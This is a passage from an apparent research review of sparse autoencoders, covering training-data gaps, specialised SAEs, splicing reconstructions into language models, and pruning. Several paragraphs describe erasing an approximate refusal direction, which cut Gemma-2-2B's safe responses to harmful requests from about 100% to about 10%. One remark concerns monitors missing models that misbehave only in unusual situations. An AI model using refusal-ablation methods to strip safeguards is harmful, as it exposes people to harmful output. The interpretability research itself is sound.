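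This is good evidence that a gap in the training text can keep an SAE from learning a compact representation of an important behaviour. However, it comes from one very small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and text. The researchers also didn't measure how often the model refuses with each SAE spliced in. They did remove the chat SAE's best latent direction from the model's activations, which stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing $r$ itself, but that test otherwise used the model's original activations rather than an SAE's reconstruction. Because the web SAE reconstructs $r$ poorly, splicing it in probably weakens refusal, but we don't know whether it does so enough for the model to comply.

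### How well web-text SAEs transfer to chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that SAEs trained on web text usually don't fail badly on chats, which suggests that web text doesn't leave out most of what a chat model does. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. They then tested these SAEs on chats, first with the base model's activations and then with the chat model's.

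Changing the text from general pages to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and changing the model added another 2% to 3%. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models and chats. The chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data, so the gap might have been larger if they had had more.

The two Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations. That would explain why switching to the chat model made little difference, but it explains less fully why switching to chats did so little harm, since the SAEs themselves had trained on general text.

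Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B, using the SAE from the base model. They chose the latents whose activation rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. One latent gave a cosine similarity of 0.10, eight gave 0.30 and 64 gave 0.51. As in the Qwen experiment, the SAE with no special exposure to chats had no single latent for refusal.

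Still, its latents contained much of what the model needed in order to refuse. When the researchers erased the 64-latent direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from about 100% to about 10%, the same drop as when they erased the true direction. When they added the 64-latent direction to activations on harmless requests, the model refused about half the time.

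The directions were more useful for some models than for others. Choosing the 64 latents by how they responded in the *base* model gave a cosine similarity of 0.34, and only five of those latents were also on the chat model's list. Galichin and colleagues conclude that instruction training mostly makes existing features active in new situations, which they call feature drift. If so, an SAE can learn the features that the chat model combines to produce refusal without seeing examples of refusal. General text may contain enough examples of danger, prohibition and apology.

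This weakens the simplest version of the gap explanation. The web-text SAE has no single latent that cleanly represents refusal, but a spliced model might still refuse by using dozens of latents together. The SAE would have to activate all of them by the right amounts on each harmful request. The erasure experiment doesn't test whether it does, because the researchers already knew the true direction when they chose the weights.

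### Finding more examples of a rare subject

A general collection of training text can also have a gap in a subject it includes, if the subject appears too rarely. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) introduces Specialized SAEs for such subjects. The method starts with a small sample of text on the subject, searches a large collection for similar passages, and continues training an existing SAE on them without changing the number of latents.

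In their main experiment, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to search OpenWebText, which had also supplied the original SAE's training data. They compared several search methods. One ranked passages by the keywords they shared with the sample. Another, called dense retrieval, turned each passage into a vector and looked for vectors close to those of the sample. A third reranked the results of the other two, using gradients to estimate which passages would most improve the SAE on the sample.

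Each method selected 13.9 million tokens for further training of an SAE for Google's Gemma-2b. The control was the same SAE trained further on the whole of OpenWebText. At the same number of active latents, the model predicted physics papers better with any of the specialised SAEs spliced in than with the control. Dense retrieval worked better than keywords, and reranking by gradients helped a little more.

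The keyword version did much worse on a second test, a set of physics questions and instructions in a different format. Repeated training on the small sample alone also improved results on papers but worsened them on the questions. In both cases, the SAE had apparently learned something about how physics papers are written as well as about physics. An SAE can therefore have a gap for a format as well as for a subject, and testing it on text from the same source would not reveal a gap for format.

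The useful passages came from OpenWebText, so the original SAE had access to text of this kind. Muhamed and colleagues increased its share of the training data, which raised the frequency $f$ of physics features without changing the language model or the size of the dictionary. This worked, as we should expect if the general SAE had neglected these features because they were rare in its training text.

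They also checked whether each token in the physics papers was among the ten that at least one latent promoted most. The SAE with dense retrieval covered many more of the rare tokens than the control, including many physics terms, so the dictionary changed in the intended direction. However, a latent can promote a word without firing in the right context, so greater coverage of rare words doesn't mean that the spliced model is better at physics.

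### Giving more weight to bad reconstructions

Even within physics, some features are rarer than others, and ordinary training still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore changed the objective too. If $\ell$ is the training loss on one example, ordinary training minimises its average. Their alternative, called tilted risk, is

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\ell}\right]$$

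When $t$ is close to zero, this is nearly the same as the average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it shows how much influence each example has on the next training step. In a batch of $N$ examples, the weight of example $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{e^{t\ell_1} + \dots + e^{t\ell_N}}$$

Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, 99 have a loss of 1 and one badly reconstructed example has a loss of 3. In ordinary training, each example has a weight of 1%. The badly reconstructed example's weight rises to 7% with $t = 1$ and 80% with $t = 3$.

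Muhamed and colleagues tested an extreme version on a tiny language model that writes children's stories. They set $t$ to a billion, so that training in effect minimized only the error on the worst example in each batch. The resulting SAE reconstructed rare tokens more accurately than an ordinary SAE of the same size, but its average error was slightly higher. Ordinary training had therefore improved the average at the expense of rare tokens, as expected from the argument from frequency. However, these SAEs had only 64 latents, and such a small dictionary probably makes the competition between common and rare features unusually severe.

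In the physics experiment, adding the tilt to dense retrieval increased the share of rare tokens among those the latents promoted. Within the usual range of active latents, the spliced model predicted about as well on average as it did without the tilt. Another language model, given a written explanation of each latent, was also better at predicting when the tilted SAE's latents would fire. Specialised training without the tilt had not improved on the control in that test.

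The tilt is a limited remedy for rarity because it gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and these may be common. The token with the worst reconstruction could be one with an enormous activation, like those that Delisle and Tan studied. A rare feature must also appear in a batch before the tilt can help. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear in about one batch in 244. The tilt could give it up to 4,096 times its ordinary weight in that batch, but in the other 243 the extra weight would go to something else. Searching for relevant text helps because it puts the feature in more batches.

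### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested their SAEs on a practical task using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in its training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead. They then found the SAE latents most responsible for the gender signal, switched them off, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

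The original classifier was 61.9% accurate overall, but only 24.4% accurate on its worst group. Editing it with general SAEs raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.0%. Editing it with specialised SAEs, which were trained further on 8 million tokens similar to five of the biographies, raised it to 88.5%.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after the edit. Accuracy on the worst group was then 89.0% with the general SAEs and 89.5% with the specialised ones. The general SAEs had evidently captured enough of the gender signal for the classifier to recover, but the specialised ones allowed a cleaner edit before retraining.

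A second version of the test imitated a dictionary with large gaps by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each general SAE. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 48.6%, and retraining raised it to only 57.1%. Further training on the retrieved biographies, still with 4,096 latents, raised these figures to 78.8% and 88.5%. The choice of text therefore matters much more when the dictionary has few latents.

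Gender and profession are common subjects, so the case study is better evidence about adapting an SAE to a task than about rare abilities. It also measures how well researchers can edit a classifier through the SAE latents, not which abilities the language model would lose with the SAEs spliced in.

### SAEs for medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone. They ran two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and trained the SAEs on the activations from layer 20. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, Google's general SAEs for the same models.

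At every sparsity level, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general SAEs and recovered more of the loss. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. A sample of Gemma Scope latents that fired on the same text included latents for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

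O'Neill and colleagues also found that the medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict with a linear function of the activation than Gemma Scope's. Engels and colleagues had argued that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, the resulting error should be predictable in this way. The finding therefore fits the idea that the general SAEs had missed medical features and the specialised SAEs had learned them.

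Part of the improvement may have come from the format. Multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams made up about 94% of the examples, and the researchers put all of the text into one layout so that the SAE wouldn't use latents to represent layout differences. The training text was therefore narrow in style as well as subject, and Muhamed and colleagues' physics results suggest that an SAE can adapt to either. A test on doctors' notes or patients' letters would help separate the effects of style and subject.

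Neither group tested what its specialised SAEs lost on other kinds of text. Splicing in the chat SAE greatly increased the model's prediction loss on web text, which suggests that specialised SAEs could miss a lot there. In an SAE of fixed size, training on a narrower range of text probably moves the gap to other kinds of text. That is acceptable to someone who wants to inspect a model's medical reasoning, but someone looking for unknown behaviours doesn't know which text to train on.

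O'Neill and colleagues also cite a result from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) on GPT-2 small, in which SAE reconstructions reduced performance by 10% on task-specific data and by 40% on general data. They don't specify the task or how performance was measured, and it is unclear from their summary whether the two kinds of data were used to train the SAEs or to test the model. If the SAEs were trained on them, performance fell four times as much with general training data, which would be unusually direct evidence for the gap explanation. The result would have little bearing on that explanation if they were test data.

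### When the more common languages have fewer latents

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, studied public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs' training text was 74% English, and the rest was German, Spanish, French and Italian. These five languages had fewer latents of their own than the ten others in the study, which included Thai, Korean and Turkish. A simple frequency rule would predict the reverse, with more latents for the languages that are most common in the training text.

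The result depends heavily on which latents Andrylie and colleagues counted as specific to a language. A latent had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens in that language and in at least 98% of the examples, and it had to fire less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 of about two million latents met these conditions.

An SAE trained on a lot of English can have separate latents for legal English, cookery, sarcasm and thousands of other things. Each may fire on far fewer than 10% of English tokens, so none would count. If the same SAE was trained on very little Thai, it may have a few latents that fire on almost anything in Thai, and all of those would count. Andrylie and colleagues similarly suggest that English latents may be too fine-grained for their method. They think this could be why steering with the English-specific latents gave different results from steering with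 those of other languages, and may have little effect on the model's predictions.

The count could therefore be higher for a rare language because the SAE represents it less precisely. This is compatible with the argument from frequency, which predicts coarser latents for rare subjects than for common ones. However, the result rules out using the number of latents specific to a subject to measure how well the SAE covers it.

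Related languages also complicate the count, because a latent that fires on both Spanish and Italian would fail the test for either one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since Portuguese is just as closely related to them and was among the languages with more latents of their own.

The study showed that an SAE can learn something about languages that were nearly absent from its training text. Names, quotations and stray pages may have supplied enough examples, or the latents may respond to something more general, such as unfamiliar scripts. A few latents were less specific than their labels, including a Japanese one that also fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. A latent like that might give later layers the information that the text isn't in English, while the information needed to continue a Thai sentence stays in the error.

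Specialised subjects can also have usable latents. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to decide which words in a model's worked solutions deserved credit during training. In geometry problems, the highest-scoring latents included ones for spheres, coordinate systems and volume. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this method gave an average accuracy of 38.7% on six maths tests, compared with 36.5% when raw activations replaced the latents. The improvement suggests that the latents carry useful mathematical information. But because the finished model runs without the SAE, the result doesn't show whether the model could still solve the problems from reconstructed activations.

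### Why a similar direction may not preserve the behaviour

Several of these studies use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A general SAE might achieve a high cosine similarity on maths or medicine, and it would be tempting to conclude that it preserves the model's abilities there. But a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves room for a large error. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, the error contains at least a fraction

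$$1 - c^2$$

of the activation's squared length. At $c = 0.95$ this is 9.75%, so the error is at least 31% as long as the activation itself.

Suppose every activation has a length of 10 and consists of a part of length 9.5 that is the same for every token and a perpendicular part of length 3.12 that depends on the text. A reconstruction containing only the constant part would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with every activation, yet it would lose all information about the text. Real SAEs do much better, but a high cosine similarity can come from the part of the activation that matters least.

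The refusal experiment on Gemma-2-2B provides a more realistic case. The direction that Galichin and colleagues erased had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction. If we treat the refusal signal as a vector along the true direction, removing its component along the erased one leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.51^2} \approx 0.86$$

The model nevertheless complied with about 90% of the harmful requests. This calculation is approximate, because the researchers erased the direction at every layer and may have removed other information that refusal depends on. Still, refusal could have almost disappeared while most of the refusal direction remained in the activations.

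The same experiment also shows that a low cosine similarity can be misleading. A score of 0.51 suggests a poor match, and the 64 latents together accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, but that was enough to control most of the model's refusals.

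## Which tasks get worse when a reconstruction is inserted?

Few researchers have tested a spliced model on questions with right and wrong answers, and none of the published tests found so far compares common abilities with rare ones. The tests cover reading, general knowledge and images, but not arithmetic, programming or long answers. They still give some evidence about which abilities are lost first, because some very common abilities failed.

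### Two reading tests for GPT-2 small

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-2 small 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The intact model got 26.6% right. The researchers then inserted Joseph Bloom's residual-stream SAEs, the ones Gurnee had used, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell only a little with SAEs in early layers but appreciably with SAEs in late layers.

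They sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether both models, only the original, only the spliced model, or neither answered correctly. The change in cross-entropy had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, as did the reconstruction error. The rise in loss on a question therefore didn't help predict whether the spliced model would still answer it correctly. One possible explanation is that the loss is averaged over the whole passage, and the answer is only a small part of it. Splicing at layer 11 gave about the same loss as splicing at layer 10, but lower accuracy.

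Splicing could make the right answer to a question less likely at one layer and more likely at another. The researchers found no strong tendency for particular questions to suffer at every layer, and they called the errors "quasi-random". If splicing always removed some identifiable kind of knowledge first, we would expect the same questions to fail repeatedly.

LAMBADA is a poor test of rare abilities. The answer is usually a name or noun that the passage makes clear, so the test measures reading more than specialised knowledge. GPT-2 small also failed 734 of the 1,000 questions with its original activations, so it could get worse on only the other 266. In a few cases, accuracy counted an improvement even though the right answer had become less likely, because the words the model had originally ranked higher became even less likely and the spliced model gave the right answer.

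### Passages longer than the SAE's training text

The same researchers also used the Children's Book Test, which gives the model 20 sentences of a story and then a sentence with a common noun missing. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right. It got almost none right with an SAE in an early layer, but kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy with one in a late layer. The pattern was the opposite on LAMBADA, where SAEs in early layers did less harm.

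The likely reason is the length of the stories. Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and 20 sentences of a story run well past that. When the researchers tried web text in passages of 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the increase in loss from inserting the reconstruction all stayed reasonable up to position 128 and rose steeply afterwards, especially in the early layers. At the last layer, the SAE worked reasonably well until about position 200.

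One suggestion was that the SAEs couldn't represent positions they had never seen. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position in the passage, and an SAE trained on 128 positions couldn't have learned the others. One of the researchers thought this explained most of the error at the first layer. He was less convinced about later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them.

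Filling in an ordinary noun in a children's story is one of the most common abilities a language model has, yet it disappeared almost completely. Ranking words, topics or skills by rarity would not have predicted this. A gap in the training data would explain the failure much better, since the SAE's training text never included positions beyond 128. Training on longer passages might well repair it, so the result doesn't show what an SAE without this gap would lose first.

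One commenter saw the result as further evidence that SAEs fail on text even slightly unlike their training data, which would make them unreliable for catching a model that misbehaves only in unusual situations. Another replied that unusual behaviour can occur without unusual activations. The forgery request could be an example, if it activates only familiar features. The book test can't settle the disagreement because its activations were unlike those the SAE was trained on.

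### Questions about images

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. The model converts a picture into tokens and processes them together with the tokens of the question. They trained SAEs on captioned images for five of the model's middle layers, then spliced them in and measured its accuracy on three visual question-answering tests. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced the activations of the image tokens only, but replacing the activations of all tokens reduced it to near chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

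The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the SAEs' training data, which was mostly captions with simple instructions, and the tests, which used harder multiple-choice questions. The SAEs failed completely on the tests even though they had recovered a respectable share of the loss on held-out captions.

The small number of active latents may matter as well as the mismatch. These SAEs used an average of only 5 per token, whereas the SAEs in the Qwen chat experiment used between 57 and 75. Five may be enough to continue a caption but too few to keep track of a question and its possible answers. Rajaram and colleagues didn't retrain the SAEs with more active latents or with questions in the training data, so we can't separate the two explanations.

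The mild result for image tokens is also weaker evidence of good reconstruction than it seems. In another experiment, Rajaram and colleagues found that setting the activations of all image tokens to zero in early layers ruined the model's descriptions of pictures, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence. They conclude that the model moves information from the image tokens to the text tokens in its early and middle layers. If so, the SAEs at layers 16, 20 and 24 could reconstruct image tokens badly without much effect on the answers. But a coherent description can be wrong, so coherence is only a rough guide to how much the model still needs the image tokens.

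Splicing sometimes helps vision models. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting them, reports that SAE reconstructions lowered the cross-entropy of image models at some layers, with larger drops in later layers. Its developers suggest that the SAE may be removing noise. Zeng and colleagues described such an effect a year later, in a different kind of model.

### Specialist knowledge and everyday scenes

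*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) comes closest to comparing rare and common abilities. It reports multiple-choice test scores for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with and without an SAE spliced in. MMLU consists of exam questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects. HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, usually about an everyday activity. The last column of the table gives the score after a repair, described below.

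| Model | Test | Original | With SAE | With SAE, after repair |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.7% |

If SAEs lost specialised knowledge first, MMLU scores should fall further than HellaSwag scores in all three models. In the 9B model they did, by 5.8 points against 2.9. In the 27B model, HellaSwag fell further, by 4.3 points against 1.2 for MMLU. Based on the standard errors Chen and colleagues report, the gap between the two falls is more than three standard errors in each of these models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2B model, MMLU fell 5.1 points and HellaSwag 4.1, which is too small a difference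 to show which was affected more.

These figures are raw points, unadjusted for the tests' unequal difficulty. MMLU also tests more than rare knowledge. Many of its questions concern well-known facts, and all require the model to choose from a list of options, so a splice that damaged this common skill would lower the score in every subject. Chen and colleagues give a single score for the whole test, so we can't see whether, say, scores fell more in professional law than in school geography. The three models also have different SAEs, and the reversal might come from one SAE being unusually good or bad.

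A third test, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points, but each score had a standard error of at least 1.5 points, so these falls could be due to chance.

### Repairing the model around the SAE

The repair in the last column leaves the SAE alone and changes the language model. Chen and colleagues use low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of retraining a large network. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a fixed matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

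$$Wx + ABx$$

where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide, so that together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The goal is to make the spliced model's predictions match the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. For the public Gemma SAEs, the researchers adapted only the layers after the splice, because changing earlier layers would have altered how many latents fired.

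Adapting the models on 15 million tokens reduced the increase in loss caused by the splice by 30% to 55%, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. It also restored 26% to 45% of the points that the splice had removed on MMLU and HellaSwag.

Some of that may be general improvement. With the SAE removed and the adapters left in, the 2B model scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, one point higher than the original model. With the SAE in place, the adapters had added 1.2 points. But the pattern isn't consistent, because the adapters alone lowered the 9B model's MMLU score by 1.2 points.

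A successful repair doesn't show that the SAE captured the original behaviour. Let $g$ be the original model's later layers and $g'$ the adapted ones. The original prediction is $g(h)$, and the plain splice gives $g(\hat{h})$. The repair shows that $g'(\hat{h})$ is close to $g(h)$, but a researcher who reads the latents to understand the original model needs to know about $g$.

Adapters after the splice can improve predictions by learning to read information that the reconstruction contains in a form the original layers couldn't use, or by learning to guess better when the information is missing. Suppose an SAE reconstructs both Ashby-de-la-Zouch and Melton Mowbray identically, as a market town in Leicestershire. Later layers can't distinguish the two towns using that reconstruction alone. But if most of the training questions about such towns concern pork pies, the adapters can learn to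 answer as if the town were Melton Mowbray. This would raise the score without restoring the distinction between the towns.

Adapters before the splice are a third way to restore the ability. They can change the activation so that the missing information passes through latents the SAE already has. But the repaired model then represents the ability differently from the model that users run.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a related risk with end-to-end SAEs, that the spliced model might reach the right answer by a different route through the later layers. It therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations there. Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in their own method. Over 500,000 tokens, adaptation brought the spliced model's later activations slightly closer to the original model's. Adapting only the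 first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the full improvement, which suggests that the correction is fairly simple. Both results are evidence against an elaborate new route, at least on average.

Nearly the same procedure can teach a model a new ability. *Resa* (2025) trains an SAE on the activations of a model that is good at reasoning, inserts it into another model of the same design, and trains adapters to accommodate it. The aim is for the second model to have the first one's reasoning ability after the SAE is removed. If training around an SAE can add an ability, a better benchmark score after such training doesn't by itself show that the SAE had preserved the ability being tested.

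The repair also made some predictions worse. Chen and colleagues compared 15 million tokens before and after adaptation, and 37% of them had a higher loss afterwards. Most of the improvement came from reductions of about 0.01 to 1 nat on many tokens, and it was greatest on tokens that the spliced model already predicted well. If a splice had destroyed a few rare abilities outright, this kind of training would put little pressure on the model to restore them.

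### How much depends on the layer

Most studies of splicing measure only the loss, but they show that the damage depends strongly on where the SAE is inserted. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at three sites: the residual stream, the output of the attention sublayer and the output of the feed-forward sublayer (MLP). They replaced one of these at a time with its SAE reconstruction and measured how much of the model's original performance on educational web pages the reconstruction recovered.

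In the first two layers, SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP recovered most of the performance. Recovery dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4 and then improved gradually through the rest of the model. He et al. suggest that the model mixes its features more heavily in those early layers. Allowing more active latents hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved recovery.

SAEs for attention outputs recovered less than the other two kinds, even though, as noted earlier, splicing a reconstruction into an attention output usually does little damage. Both can be true if He and colleagues score recovery relative to removing the component, since removing an attention output may also do little damage.

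He and colleagues trained and evaluated their SAEs only on web text, although the model is a chat model. A spliced chat model might do well on web text but badly in conversation. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that one of Google's SAEs raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and by 0.886 in the chat version. Both figures come from web text, so we can't infer from them whether the chat version can still hold a conversation.

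*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) reports the most extreme differences between layers. They spliced SAEs into Meta's Llama-3-8B and measured how often its most likely next token on ordinary web text stayed the same. It stayed the same 67% of the time with the SAE at layer 30, but only 0.8% of the time with the SAE at layer 4, where nearly every common prediction changed. They traced the error through the model and found that early-layer SAEs began with a larger error, which later layers then amplified. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small.

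Their method probably exaggerates the damage, because they kept only the strongest latents on each token, regardless of the rule the SAE had used in training. At layer 16, their spliced model had a loss equivalent to about 7.4 nats. Chen and colleagues spliced a different SAE into the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, and measured a loss of 2.6 nats.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tried two short deductions. In the first, the model was given the premises that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira, a violinist, is a musician, and had to finish the sentence "Mira is not completely". The original model continued with "silent". With the SAE at layer 12, the model produced an exclamation mark, but with the SAE at layer 24 it gave the right answer. The model with the SAE at layer 24 failed on the second prompt, which was about whether an enzyme is insoluble.

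At layer 24, the spliced model still got the first deduction right, although its top choice on web text matched the original model's only 47% of the time. It could have got the answer by copying the phrase "completely silent" from earlier in the prompt. Copying is one of the most common things a language model does, so this result doesn't show that a rare skill outlasted common ones.

### Several SAEs at once

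Inserting more SAEs increases the damage until common predictions get worse too. Chen and colleagues spliced public SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at several layers at once. The loss was 2.60 nats with one SAE, 3.55 with three, and 9.88 with five. Ignoring the context and predicting each token from its overall frequency would give a lower loss than 9.88.

Damage to rare abilities alone would be unlikely to produce such a high average loss. If half of the predictions had kept a loss of 2 nats, the other half would have to average about 17.8 nats, which gives the right token a probability of around 1 in 50 million. So severe enough damage also ruins common predictions. Bushnaq's illustration, in which a model loses 95% of its circuits and still gets many common predictions roughly right, would not describe this model. The experiment can't show whether rare abilities or common predictions got worse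 first, because the researchers measured only the average loss at each step.

The damage depends on more than the number of SAEs. Seven SAEs at a different set of layers did less damage than five, with a loss of 7.83 nats, and adapting the model reduced that loss to 2.78. In *ReSAE* (2026), replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B raised the loss only from 2.260 to 2.398, with 320 active latents per token. However, each of these SAEs received the original activation for its layer, which was an easier task than working from activations that earlier SAEs had already changed.

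An image classifier's accuracy also depends on how much of the model researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced a few late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every token.

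### Tests of particular skills

Some studies examine a specific skill in detail, but their designs can't show what a reconstruction loses. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks at tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Switching off the latents that seemed to serve each task lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, accuracy was 95.7% with five chosen latents switched off, compared with 98.3% with random ones switched off. But the reconstruction error was added back each time, so the experiment shows only which latents a task uses.

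*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies three very common skills in Google's Gemma-3 1B: copying, making verbs agree with their subjects, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It tests whether researchers can predict the effect of changing several latents together from the effects of changing them one at a time. Across six SAEs, reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with how often these predictions got the direction of the effect wrong (correlations from −0.11 to −0.01). SAEs with more accurate reconstructions therefore didn't give more reliable predictions, even for these basic skills. The study doesn't report whether the model could still perform the skills with a reconstruction inserted.

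The best-controlled test of whole generated texts is in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024). The paper trained small models on artificial languages with exact grammars, inserted SAEs, and counted how many of the resulting sentences were grammatical. A wrong choice early in a sentence can spoil the rest of it, which a test of single tokens would miss. The paper averaged its results over the SAEs' settings and didn't compare rare grammatical constructions with common ones.

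Some chemical features are easy to count in a dataset. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that converts a molecule's written formula into a vector and back. They chose their SAE partly because the model could still recover the original molecule from its reconstructions. One of its 6,144 latents detected nitrate groups without error, although only 5,167 of the 5 million molecules in the training data contain one.

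This is only weak evidence against the idea that SAEs leave out rare features, because nitrates are common enough that the dictionary should include them. They appear in 5,167 of 5 million molecules, or about one in 970. By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of 6,144 latents should reach features that occur about once in 6,000 inputs. Even in a small dictionary, two features of similar frequency can differ in how reliably the SAE captures them. Cyanamide is about as rare as nitrate, but its latent was much less reliable, with a score of 0.667 where 1 is perfect.

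## Do pruned, quantised and smaller models lose rare abilities first?

Researchers studied other ways of approximating a neural network long before they studied splicing. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. A developer can also train a smaller model. These methods change the network itself, so tests of them are only indirect evidence about SAEs. But many of these tests measure the damage separately for each type of ability, which few splicing tests do.

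### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate its effect from chance differences between training runs. Average accuracy was 76.7% for the unpruned networks, 75.9% with half the weights removed and 72.6% with 90% removed. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by a different amount from the average, and found that 170 classes differed at 50% pruning and 637 at 90%. About 50 classes would pass such a test by chance, so the effect at 50% is real but smaller than the count of 170 suggests.

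The researchers also found 2,193 images, about 4% of the test set, on which the most common answer of the 30 networks pruned by 50% differed from that of the 30 intact ones. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 produced 2,019 such images, with almost no change in average accuracy. Many of the 2,193 were therefore probably images on which the networks' vote was nearly tied.

In a follow-up study, 85 people described a sample of images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to contain several objects (59% versus 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% versus 9%). The unpruned networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly.

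Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms less frequent cases. They report that in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, uncommon attributes were over-represented among the affected images. Their ImageNet results are more about difficulty than rarity, though. Most ImageNet classes have roughly equal numbers of photographs, so these results can't show whether rare classes suffer first. And a network that changes its answer on a mislabelled photograph hasn't clearly lost an ability.

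### Language models lose facts before copying

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four language models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Some tests required the model to recall a fact from training. In others, the prompt contained the answer, or examples from which the model could work it out. The table gives the largest share of weights the researchers could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

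| Task | Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|---:|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Answer from a supplied passage | TriviaQA | 50% |
| Answer from a supplied passage | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Give a made-up answer from the passage | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Linear classifier | 60% |
| Learn a rule from examples | Small neural network | 60% |
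| Learn a rule from examples | Decision tree | 70% |

Smaller models also lost fact recall before they lost the ability to answer questions from a supplied passage. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one from the same family reduced accuracy on fact recall by more than 5%. When the passage was supplied, even a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

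Jin and colleagues conjecture that the parameters needed to store facts grow in proportion to the number of facts, while many in-context skills can share a small set. A model uses any one fact on very few tokens but looks up something earlier in the text very often, so the result fits the idea that rare abilities are lost first. But recalling a fact differs from copying in other ways besides frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, we need to compare common facts with rare ones.

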